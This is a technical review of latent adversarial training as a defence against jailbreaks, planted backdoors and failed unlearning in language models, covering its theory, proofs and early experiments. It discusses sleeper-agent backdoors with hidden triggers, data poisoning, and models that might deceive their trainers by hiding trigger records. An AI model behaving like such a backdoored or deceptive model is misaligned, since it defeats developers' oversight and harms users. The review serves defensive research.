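# Does latent adversarial training make language models robust to unseen jailbreaks and backdoor triggers?

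## What latent adversarial training is and what it is meant to achieve

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep giving the right output while an optimiser disturbs its activations, the values it computes between input and output. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers and, more recently, on large language models. Developers can train a model only against attacks that somebody has already found, and models still fail on others. LAT is meant to reduce those failures.

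In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models to test whether they would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable ways past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI adds that finding none "is not a certificate of safety", since the result covers only the attacks in the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined models released up to October 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best safeguards now take far more expert effort to break than they used to, but that AISI's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

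More testing helps, but testing alone cannot find every prompt that makes a model fail. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta that many LAT experiments use, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024), one of the main researchers on LAT, says that human and automated testers search this space by rules of thumb, and that there will always be a gap between the failures they find and the ones nobody foresaw. LAT is meant to shrink that gap without anyone having to find the missing prompts.

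### Three kinds of failure

These failures come in three kinds. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a common example, a model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions but supplies them when the request is disguised.

A backdoor (some papers say "trojan") is bad behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) cite a "sleeper agent" that other researchers deliberately trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot test for the backdoor directly, because the model looks fine on all other inputs. In October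 2025 AISI reported joint work suggesting that data poisoning, the usual way to plant a backdoor, may be easier than people had believed.

The remaining kind concerns unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as the contents of the Harry Potter books or facts useful for making biological weapons. Relearning is the return of that knowledge after a little further training, and if a handful of examples is enough to bring it back, the model probably never lost it.

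That suspicion applies to all three. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses an unwanted capability rather than removing it, and they hope that training on perturbed activations will change the underlying circuitry. They present this as a hypothesis, and LAT could also make a model more robust for some simpler reason.

### From tokens to activations

LAT disturbs the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model computes as it processes a prompt. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and adds its result to the vectors it received. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the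 final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

A network's activations, or latents, are the numbers it computes at its hidden layers. For a prompt of $s$ tokens, the activations at one layer form an $s \times d$ table, where $d$ is the length of the vector for each token. In Llama-2-7B, $d$ is 4,096, so a twenty-token prompt gives 81,920 numbers per layer.

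An attacker who works on the prompt has to swap whole tokens, because a token can't be changed slightly. An optimiser that works on activations can adjust all 81,920 numbers at once, by arbitrarily small amounts, and use the gradient to find the best direction. The search therefore takes little compute. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat, their LAT recipe needed 9 times as many passes through the network as plain fine-tuning toward refusals. R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial prompts during training, needed 6,558 times as many as plain fine-tuning.

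### The two objectives

The standard way to write adversarial training comes from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed it as two nested problems. For comparison with LAT, split the network at some layer into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the input into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into output probabilities. Input-space adversarial training is then

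$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

and latent adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the output the developer wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the training examples. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives $y$ less probability. The two lines differ in where they apply the disturbance $\delta$. In the first line, $\delta$ alters the input and must come from a set $S$ of permitted changes. For text, $x+\delta$ means an edited prompt, since a number can't be added to a word. In the second line, $\delta$ alters the activations, and its length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared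 entries, may not exceed the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$.

The inner problem, the max, is an attack that finds the permitted disturbance that raises the loss most. The outer problem, the min, is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that disturbance. As Mądry and colleagues stress, a model that keeps the loss small for every permitted disturbance is guaranteed to resist every permitted attack. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses only the worst disturbance that a search finds. The guarantee also does not cover attacks outside the permitted set, where an unforeseen jailbreak may well lie.

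### One training step

Suppose the training example is a harmful request $x$, with a refusal $y$ as the desired answer and a compliant answer $\tilde y$ as the bad one. The model first processes the request up to the chosen layer, producing the activations $f_\theta(x)$.

The attack comes next. With the weights frozen, the optimiser looks for a $\delta$ that makes the compliant answer likely and the refusal unlikely. In Sheshadri and colleagues' version it minimises

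$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(\tilde y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big).$$

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of $\delta$, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, PGD scales it back to length $\varepsilon$, which is the "projection". For example, the LAT baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 iterations with $\varepsilon = 6.0$.

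Now the roles switch. The disturbance stays fixed and the weights move, with $y$ and $\tilde y$ trading places in the loss:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P\big(y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(\tilde y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big).$$

LAT thus trains the model to refuse while its perturbed internal activations push it toward compliance. The 2026 recipe makes four weight updates in each round of LAT and trains for 500 steps in total. It updates only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters), not the original weights.

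Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the model's activations only at the prompt's positions, not at the answer's. The text after the prompt is the compliant answer during the attack and the refusal during the defence, so a perturbation tied to the words of one would make no sense when applied to the other.

A model trained on these terms alone could satisfy them by refusing everything, so there is a third term, computed on ordinary harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues compute it with no disturbance present and tried two forms. In their Llama 2 experiments, they trained the model on good answers to benign prompts. In their Llama 3 experiments, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the new model's predictions and those of a frozen copy of the original. They found that this generally worked better.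 In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply their KL term with the disturbance present, so the model has to stay helpful on benign prompts under the same kind of disturbance that it must resist on harmful ones.

### What the adversary aims at, and where

The attack above is targeted, meaning that it pushes the model toward a specified bad output. In untargeted LAT, the adversary maximises the loss on the desired output $y$, which pushes the model away from $y$ but not toward any particular alternative. On a harmful request, an untargeted adversary can therefore succeed by making the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, while a targeted adversary has to make it comply.

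Untargeted LAT needs only examples of good behaviour, while targeted LAT also needs examples of the bad behaviour, though not of the inputs that cause it. Targeted LAT therefore assumes that the developer has foreseen the kind of harm and that only the inputs are unforeseen. That assumption seems fair for jailbreaks, since companies know quite well which requests they want refused, but it is a stronger one for backdoors, because a planted behaviour could be anything.

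Some methods compute the disturbance directly instead of searching for it. They subtract the average activation on harmful prompts from the average on benign ones, and adding the result makes a harmful request look benign to the later layers. Chen and colleagues object that both this approach and targeted LAT produce one disturbance at a time, which usually leads to one style of harmful answer, while real jailbreaks draw out many. Their method searches for a set of disturbances together. It measures how each one shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over harmful prompts, makes these shifts the columns of a matrix $C$, and maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm is at most the sum of the columns' lengths, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so the search favours disturbances whose effects are strong and unlike one another.

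Researchers choose which layers to attack largely by trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers than from attacking one, with a separate bound for each. They settled on four layers spread evenly through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks, and 4, 12, 20 and 28 for backdoors). Chen and colleagues insert their disturbances early and measure the effect late, because they think early layers mostly hold meaning and later ones determine behaviour. The bound $\varepsilon$ is also hard to choose. In images, it can be set small enough that people cannot see the change, but a distance of 6.0 in activation space has no comparable interpretation. Activations also vary much more along some directions than others, so a bound that treats all directions alike is, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, "arguably unnatural".

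Embedding-space adversarial training disturbs the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, before any layer has processed them, so it is LAT with the split at the very start of the network. Papers usually treat it as a separate method, but many recipes combine the two, which makes it harder to tell which one produced a result. The 2026 recipe attacks the embeddings along with layers 8, 16 and 24, and Sheshadri and colleagues' main jailbreak defence adds LAT to embedding-space training.

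Two other defences serve as baselines. Refusal training (RT) fine-tunes a model toward refusals and away from harmful answers without an adversary, which is the training step above with $\delta$ set to zero. Representation rerouting (RR), also called circuit breaking, trains the model to turn its activations on harmful content away from their original direction, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent.

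### The attacker LAT is meant for

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who types text, like any chatbot user, and cannot edit the running model's activations. It also covers failures caused by ordinary inputs that happen to contain a trigger. LAT perturbs the activations only during training, as a stand-in for inputs that nobody has thought of. It has therefore failed at its purpose if the model resists activation attacks but still falls to a new prompt.

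Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack its internals by changing its activations or fine-tuning its weights. Researchers call these model tampering attacks and also use them as tests. Casper compares such testing with structural engineering, where a building might have to bear five times the load it will ever carry. The engineer's test applies more of the same load, but a disturbance to layer 16 differs from a cleverly worded prompt. The theory of LAT has to establish whether the disturbance counts as a heavier version of the same stress.

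### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. The grader is generally another language model, and the measured rate depends heavily on how strict it is. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the unmodified Llama2-7B-chat with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for strings of tokens that make a model comply when added to a request. The success rate was 16.8% with StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, and 41.7% with the grader from the HarmBench test suite. After reading the answers, the team estimated that in some cases most of the successes counted by StrongREJECT, the stricter of the two, were false positives. Papers often use different graders, and their success rates are then not comparable.

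It also matters whether the attack was held out, meaning that the defence did not use that type of attack in training. The same attack can be held out for one defence but not for another. R2D2 trains on GCG prompts, so a GCG test measures how well it resists an attack it was trained against. For LAT, which trains on no adversarial prompts of any kind, the same test measures whether its robustness carries over to a new attack.

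Defences are tested on held-out attacks because success against a familiar attack can be misleading. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the defence's designer, and reserves six unusual image distortions, such as adversarial fog and snow, for testing. It scores a classifier's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy that training on that attack would achieve. For classifiers trained against small changes to every pixel, raising the limit on those changes from 4 to 16 lifted the score on that familiar attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average score on the six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Both held-out scores are well above the 14.0 of a classifier with no adversarial training, so some robustness carried over to the unforeseen attacks, but past a certain point, training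 against larger pixel changes reduced it.

A held-out attack is only a substitute for an unforeseen one. The model has not trained on it, but the researchers know it, and if they choose $\varepsilon$ or the layers by looking at the test results, knowledge of the attack leaks into the defence. Kang and colleagues say that their suite gives no exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks. A test can also be easier than it looks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales a few components inside a model's layers, rejected attacks almost equally often whether it had trained on three families of harmful prompts or on plain harmful requests alone. This may be real generalisation, or the held-out families, all of them public, may have a lot in common with a plain request once the model has processed them. Models may also have seen the standard test requests inside the attacks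 during training, so *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, built a new set of harmful goals with minimal overlap with HarmBench's.

Real attacks differ from held-out ones mainly because a real attacker adapts to the defence, while a fixed test suite is written before the defence exists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which attackers who knew how a defence operated, and adapted to it, got past most existing defences. A low success rate for held-out attacks is therefore good evidence of robustness to published attacks, but weaker evidence of robustness to new ones.

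## The theoretical case: how a disturbed activation could stand in for an unseen input

The case for LAT is that a guarantee about a region of a model's internal states could also cover an attack nobody has invented yet, if the attack puts the model into one of those states. The idea comes from an older discussion among AI safety researchers about models that behave well on average but very badly on a rare occasion.

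### From inputs to descriptions of inputs

A model that has behaved well on every training input can still have a substantial chance of failing at least once later. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model with a fixed but unknown probability of misbehaving on each input, and treats every value of that probability as equally likely at the outset. If the model behaves well on $n$ training inputs, the probability of at least one failure on the next $m$ is $m/(n+m+1)$. A model with a clean record over a million inputs therefore has about an even chance of failing somewhere in the next million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, but the calculation also assumes that later inputs resemble the earlier ones, which favors the model.

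Paul Christiano, who mentored this work at OpenAI, had proposed adversarial training as a remedy, with an adversary that searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. He deliberately set a low standard for "acceptable" behavior, which allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting. The hope is that a model can always meet this standard without becoming much worse at its job.

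The hard part is finding the inputs that make a model fail. Christiano imagined an adversary that needs $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure, so that the thirtieth takes 34 years. Some failures are impossible for the adversary to find. For example, a model might behave well unless its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody could factor when Hubinger wrote. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the prompt that makes it fail. But somebody might publish the factors after the model's release, and a prompt could then include them. Hubinger points out that the same problem arises whenever it is easier to check whether a prompt meets a condition than to write one that does. A developer who faces a backdoor with an unknown trigger has much the same problem.

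In 2019, Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. He called such a description a pseudo-input; an example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He wanted the adversary to easily find a bad pseudo-input if any exists, and a good model to easily behave acceptably on all of them. These requirements conflict. If the adversary may offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", it always succeeds, but no model could pass, because the description already contains the misbehaviour.

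Hubinger replaced the strict limit on descriptions with a weighting by probability. For each description $\alpha$, multiply the chance that deployment brings an input that fits it by the chance that the model misbehaves on such an input, and keep the largest product:

$$P(\text{misbehaves}) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \alpha).$$

The product is now small for far-fetched descriptions. It can't exceed the true probability of failure, but it can be much lower if the failures are scattered over situations that no single description covers. The larger difficulty is estimating the last factor without running the model on any matching input. Hubinger assigns this task to an overseer, such as a human who can consult the model, and concludes that the scheme is unlikely to work unless the overseer can inspect the model's internals well enough to judge what it would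 do.

### The adversary moves inside the model

Adam Jermyn's 2022 proposal, which gave latent adversarial training its name, avoids much of that estimating by letting the adversary change the model's activations. In the RSA-2048 case, the adversary doesn't need the factors or anyone's opinion about the model. If some activation records that the factors have appeared, the adversary switches it on, the model misbehaves in training, and gradient descent corrects it. The disturbed activation is in effect a pseudo-input that stands for any prompt that would put this layer into this state. Unlike a description in words, it can be run, because the later layers compute the output from it.

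Jermyn worried that such an adversary would be too strong. If a model is being trained never to write a certain word, an adversary with access to the final layer can write the word there, and training can't prevent it. He suggested keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. Researchers today still use a cap, the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, and choose the layers with some care, but they usually let the optimiser change every activation at the chosen positions.

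He also thought that LAT had to start early, because a model that had already learned to deceive its trainers might spread the record of a trigger across many activations, or in effect encrypt it, so that no modest change to the activations would flip it. Developers now mostly apply LAT as fine-tuning to finished models, which he considered hopeless if the model is robustly deceptive. Ordinary jailbreaks don't require the model to deceive its trainers, so his warning applies less to them.

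### The argument set out

As in the two training objectives, let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network before the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it. Let $x$ be a request in the training data and $x'$ a prompt that nobody has seen.

- **Coverage:** the activations of $x'$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $x$, so $\|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$.
- **Robustness:** the model gives a good answer from $f_\theta(x)+\delta$ for every disturbance $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$.
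- **Conclusion:** the model gives a good answer to $x'$.

The proof is that the difference $f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)$ is itself a permitted disturbance, and adding it to $f_\theta(x)$ gives exactly $f_\theta(x')$, which is all that the later layers receive. This doesn't depend on the wording of $x'$, so an attacker can make it as strange as they like, and nobody has to guess it in advance. The two premises also need to be true together for only one combination of layer and training request.

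The word "good" also applies only if $x$ and $x'$ call for the same answer. If $x$ is a harmful request and $x'$ is an innocent question that happens to have similar activations, the argument guarantees that the model will refuse the innocent question.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a$ and $b$. A harmful request from the training data produces $(0,0)$, and $\varepsilon = 1$, so training covers a disc of radius 1 around that point. Suppose also that before LAT, the later layers comply whenever $a+b$ exceeds 1 and refuse otherwise. The model then refuses the plain request but complies with an unseen jailbreak that produces $(0.6, 0.6)$, where the sum is 1.2.

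The adversary uses no information about this jailbreak. It moves in the direction that raises $a+b$ fastest and stops at the edge of the disc, near $(0.71, 0.71)$, where the sum is about 1.41. Training then raises the threshold to, say, 1.42, so that the model refuses even there. The model now refuses throughout the disc, including at $(0.6, 0.6)$, which lies $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.85$ from the clean activation.

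Another unseen prompt produces $(1.5, 0)$. Its distance is 1.5, so it is outside the disc, and its sum of 1.5 is still above the threshold, so the model complies. If training had raised the threshold to 1.6, the model would have refused this prompt too, but it doesn't follow from the argument that training would do so.

A larger disc can cover the second prompt, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the threshold has to rise above 2.83, so the model would refuse a harmless question that produces $(1.2, 1.0)$, which it answered under the old threshold. A real network isn't limited to moving a straight line, and can bend the boundary around harmless prompts if training includes enough of them. But if a harmless prompt lies inside the region trained for refusal, the model can't both answer it and refuse everything in that region.

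### Do unseen inputs land in the covered region?

LAT does not check the coverage premise, and the distance between two activations can change without changing what the network does. If we multiply $b$ by ten in the example and have the next layer divide it by ten, the network answers every prompt exactly as before, but the first jailbreak moves to $(0.6, 6)$, about six units from the clean activation and far outside the disc. Whether a prompt counts as covered therefore depends partly on how the network scales each coordinate of its activations, and there is no agreed way to choose those scales.

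Differences in prompt length cause another problem. A twenty-token request and a forty-token jailbreak built around it produce tables of activations of different sizes, so one can't be subtracted from the other, and the coverage premise has no literal meaning. A natural alternative is to compare their effects on the answer. The model draws on the activations at the prompt's positions when it writes its answer, so a disturbance at twenty positions might influence the answer just as twenty extra tokens would. This is plausible, but it assumes something about the later layers that no bound on distance can guarantee.

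LAT may work less well against backdoors than against jailbreaks. If a network marks its trigger with an activation that is very large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise, the cap on the adversary excludes the activation that the trigger produces. Raising the cap would include it, but would also allow many disturbances that only ruin the output. The region within the cap also moves during training. Unless developers freeze the early layers, LAT changes $f_\theta$ too, so a prompt that was inside the region at the start may be outside it at the end.

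The best reason for optimism is that hidden layers may organize prompts by meaning. Two differently worded requests can mean the same thing, and if a middle layer represents that shared meaning, their activations there may be close. Casper et al. prefer latents to inputs for roughly this reason, since latents represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form. If latents do capture meaning in this way, LAT should work better some way into the network than at the embeddings, up to the point where the adversary is close enough to the output to determine the answer directly. Researchers can test whether models that resist activation attacks also tend to resist prompt attacks, but even a strong correlation would not show that LAT covers any particular prompt.

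### Is the model robust throughout the region?

The robustness premise covers every permitted disturbance, but training tests very few. In the experiments in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), each search follows a single path, starting from no disturbance and taking ten steps of length 0.01 for each token, with a limit of 0.05. The adversary can reach the limit in five steps, which leaves five more to improve the disturbance.

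In the two-dimensional example one path is enough, because $a+b$ rises steadily in one direction. If the model also complied in a small region around $(-0.5, 0.3)$, with no slope leading there from the origin, the search would miss that region and training would leave it in place. More steps and random starting points make this less likely, but they don't rule it out. Even a perfect search would not fully guarantee the premise, because LAT minimises an average over training requests, and that average can be low while the model still fails around some of them.

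Formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists, would close this gap in principle. Christiano saw two obstacles. Verifying a complex network takes a great deal of computation, and it requires a precise definition of a catastrophic output, which nobody knows how to write. He thought the second obstacle was more serious. It is somewhat milder when LAT trains refusals, because "begins with this refusal" is easy to specify, although a model can begin with a refusal and still go on to help.

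Training may also teach the model to defeat the search. A network whose loss is nearly flat around each training point gives the optimiser no direction to follow, and its training loss looks as good as that of a network without the weakness. The reply to a version of this objection to Jermyn's proposal was that a model can't easily manipulate its own activations on purpose. That seems right, but gradient descent will keep any change that lowers the loss, whether or not the model intends it.

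### States that no prompt can produce

Only finitely many prompts of any given length exist, so they produce only finitely many points in activation space. The region that LAT trains on is continuous and contains infinitely many points. Almost every disturbed activation in it therefore corresponds to no prompt of that length, and the adversary's objective does not favor the ones that do.

The argument still holds, because a model that behaves well on more states than real inputs can produce also behaves well on the real ones. But Christiano required that it should be easy for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and LAT may break that requirement. A disturbance can leave half of a network's activations indicating a bomb-making request and the other half a cake recipe, a mixture that no text would produce. To refuse reliably in such states, the model may have to become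 more likely to refuse in response to a wide range of signals that it needs for ordinary work, or use capacity on distinctions that no real input requires.

Little training is wasted if the adversary keeps finding states close to those that real attacks produce, and the extra margin may even be useful. But if it keeps finding states far from those, training concentrates on them and may do little to fix the weaknesses that a prompt can reach. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces both the waste and the coverage, so tuning it can't remove the problem.

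### A proof for embedding attacks in a small model

Fu and Wang prove a result that connects the two kinds of attack in the special case where the adversary disturbs embeddings. They describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of why this training should help against attacks on the prompt. They study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

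The prompt in their setup contains $N$ worked examples, each a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, followed by a new vector $x_q$. A hidden rule $w$ produces every answer as $y = w^\top x$, and the model has to predict $y_q$. It multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$ and passes the result through one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information across positions. During training, the adversary may move the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker moves the last $M$ example vectors themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which is meant to resemble an adversarial suffix.

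The case where each $x$ is a single number with variance 1 shows what happens. The trained model's prediction is then

$$\hat y_q = \frac{W^2}{(1+2/N)\,W^2 + \varepsilon^2} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\right) x_q.$$

The bracket is the model's estimate of the rule $w$ from the examples, and the attacker can affect the answer only by distorting this estimate. The fraction in front shrinks the estimate. With many examples and $W = 1$, the fraction is close to 1 when $\varepsilon = 0$, one half when $\varepsilon = 1$, and one tenth when $\varepsilon = 3$. Training against larger disturbances therefore makes the model rely less on its examples, which reduces the influence of an attacker who tampers with them. It also shrinks the correct part of the answer by the same factor.

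For the general case, let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang bound the model's expected error under attack by

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The first term grows with the number and size of the attacker's changes and falls as the training bound $\varepsilon$ rises. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why training on embeddings protects against jailbreak prompts.

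That is too strong because of the $O(1)$ constant, which the proof shows is the average of $y_q^2$, the squared size of the correct answer. A model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero has an expected error of half that amount under any attack, because the error measure includes a factor of one half. So even with an enormous $\varepsilon$, the bound never guarantees that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. In deriving the bound, the proof discards a term that measures how well the prediction tracks the correct answer. The chatbot equivalent would be a model that is perfectly robust because it refuses every request, which would also make it useless.

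The problem of units also arises here, because doubling both $W$ and $\varepsilon$ changes neither the prediction nor the bound. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore helps only if training doesn't enlarge the embeddings in proportion, and the theorem doesn't determine the embedding matrix.

The proof covers a much simpler setting than a deployed model. It requires a single linear layer, a particular form of starting weights, Gaussian inputs, and training that minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. It also assumes that embeddings have no more dimensions than inputs, which holds for real models such as Llama-2-7B, whose vocabulary is far larger than its embedding dimension. Fu and Wang argue that the analogy to real models is close, because looking up a token's embedding also multiplies a matrix by a vector, in this case a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros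 elsewhere). Swapping one token for another moves the one-hot vector by $\sqrt 2$, so a bound with $\rho = \sqrt 2$ would cover every swap, but one-hot vectors are not Gaussian, so the proof doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover the hidden layers, where LAT makes most of its perturbations.

Fu and Wang also tested a consequence of the bound on real models. If very large and very small singular values both weaken robustness, a penalty on their spread should help. They added one to embedding-space adversarial training and compared the result with the same training without it, using HarmBench's grader. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the penalty lowered the success rate of GCG from 23.6% to 15.6% at nearly the same quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, while the share of answers that a grader preferred to those of an older OpenAI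 model rose from 37% to 65%. These results are decent, but they are weak evidence for the theory, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the penalised runs, and that alone could make a model more helpful and less robust. The experiments also don't test the bound's central prediction, that robustness improves as $\varepsilon$ grows, because $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 in all of them.

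## The first controlled experiments: untargeted disturbances in image and text models

Nobody can check directly whether an unseen attack falls within the region LAT trains on, so the evidence has to come from attacks not used in training. Casper et al. were, by their own account, the first to test whether LAT can remove harmful behaviour that a large language model already has. They posted the paper in March 2024 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Earlier work had mostly applied LAT to image classifiers to make them robust to small pixel changes. Casper et al. wanted to know whether it also helps against failures unlike the ones it simulates. They used an untargeted adversary throughout.

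### Planting backdoors and training without the triggers

The three experiments, one on images and two on text, share a design. The team first fine-tunes a model on data that plants eight backdoors. It then fine-tunes the model again on clean data with one of three methods, none of which uses the triggers. The methods are LAT, adversarial training on the input (for text, on the embeddings), and training with random disturbances to a hidden layer, under the same size limit as LAT. The team then tests each model on clean data, held-out attacks, and inputs that contain the triggers.

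The random disturbances test whether it matters that an optimiser picks the direction, but they are a weak baseline. In the image model, LAT disturbs a layer of about 100,000 numbers. A random vector with that many entries typically has only about 1/300 of its length along any given direction, including one that would change the answer. Training on random disturbances is therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning with a little noise. If LAT beats it, the search helps, but that doesn't mean the search finds states that real attacks produce.

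One problem in the theory is that an adversary can create states no real input would produce. Casper et al. partly address this by clipping every disturbed activation to the range that the layer shows on the current batch of undisturbed inputs. This rules out abnormally large values, but not strange combinations of normal ones.

The other problem was that distance in activation space depends on how the network scales each coordinate. The team tried a second version of the bound that allowed larger changes to neurons whose activations vary more. They found no clear difference in the results, so the choice of scale apparently didn't matter much in these experiments.

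### What the area under the trade-off curve measures

Adversarial training often lowers a model's performance on ordinary inputs, called clean performance, and developers differ in how much of a loss they will accept. Casper et al. therefore compare methods across a range of trade-offs. They run each method with several perturbation bounds, save the model at several points during training, and plot every saved model by its clean performance and its robustness. A method's Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model from that method beats on both measures. The area under the frontier is larger when a method offers more robustness at a given level of clean performance, or more clean performance at a given level of robustness.

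The paper's headline figures compare how much each method improves this area, and they are easy to misread because the percentages depend on where the area is measured from. Suppose we measure it from a corner at the starting model's scores. Adversarial training yields a model that is 1 point better on clean data and 2 points better under attack, for an area of $1 \times 2 = 2$. LAT yields one that is 1.4 and 2.4 points better, for an area of $1.4 \times 2.4 = 3.36$. LAT's area is 68% larger, although it leads by only 0.4 points on each axis. If we move the corner down by 10 points on both axes, the areas become 132 and about 141, and LAT's is only 7% larger. Casper et al. give no formula for the area, so their percentages can't be converted into points of accuracy. The percentages do show which method did better, and roughly whether the gap was large compared with what either method achieved.

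A frontier also shows only each method's best results. A developer worried about an unforeseen attack has to choose a perturbation bound, a stopping time and, for LAT, a layer without knowing how well the model will resist that attack. Casper et al. chose the layer by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. They tuned the settings that LAT shares with adversarial training equally hard for both, but LAT had the layer as an extra setting to tune.

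When they tried different layers in a text classifier, averaging three training runs per layer, the results changed smoothly from one layer to the next. This means a good layer's results were not just due to a lucky run. But the robustness scores came from the held-out attacks, so a developer without those attacks would have to choose the layer some other way.

### Images: large gains on two tests out of three

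The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Four of the eight backdoors had a patch as the trigger, and four had a "natural feature". *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), an earlier paper by Casper and others, describes both kinds. A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into the image. In one of the paper's examples, a strawberry patch on a photograph of a red wolf makes the classifier label the image "goose". A natural-feature trigger is an object that is already in the photograph and isn't one of the ImageNet classes.

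Casper et al. planted the backdoors, then trained the classifier for one pass through the clean data. The 18 held-out attacks came from a later, larger version of Kang et al.'s suite of unusual image distortions.

LAT did best on all three tests, and its models made up the entire frontier each time. Its improvement in area was 68% greater than adversarial training's on the held-out attacks, 68% greater on patch triggers, and 1.5% greater on natural-feature triggers. The last result is close to a tie, and it may be the most relevant to triggers that nobody foresees, because a trigger such as the year 2024 in a prompt is ordinary content, more like an object that happens to be in a photograph than a conspicuous pasted patch.

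The 68% on held-out attacks is also weaker evidence for LAT than it seems, because adversarial training did badly on that test. Training against small pixel changes tended to make the classifier more vulnerable to the other attacks than it had been at the start. Kang and colleagues had found that such training helped against unfamiliar distortions, though less so once the pixel changes became large. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kang and colleagues used a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while Casper et al. briefly fine-tuned a classifier with planted backdoors. LAT also beat random disturbances, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

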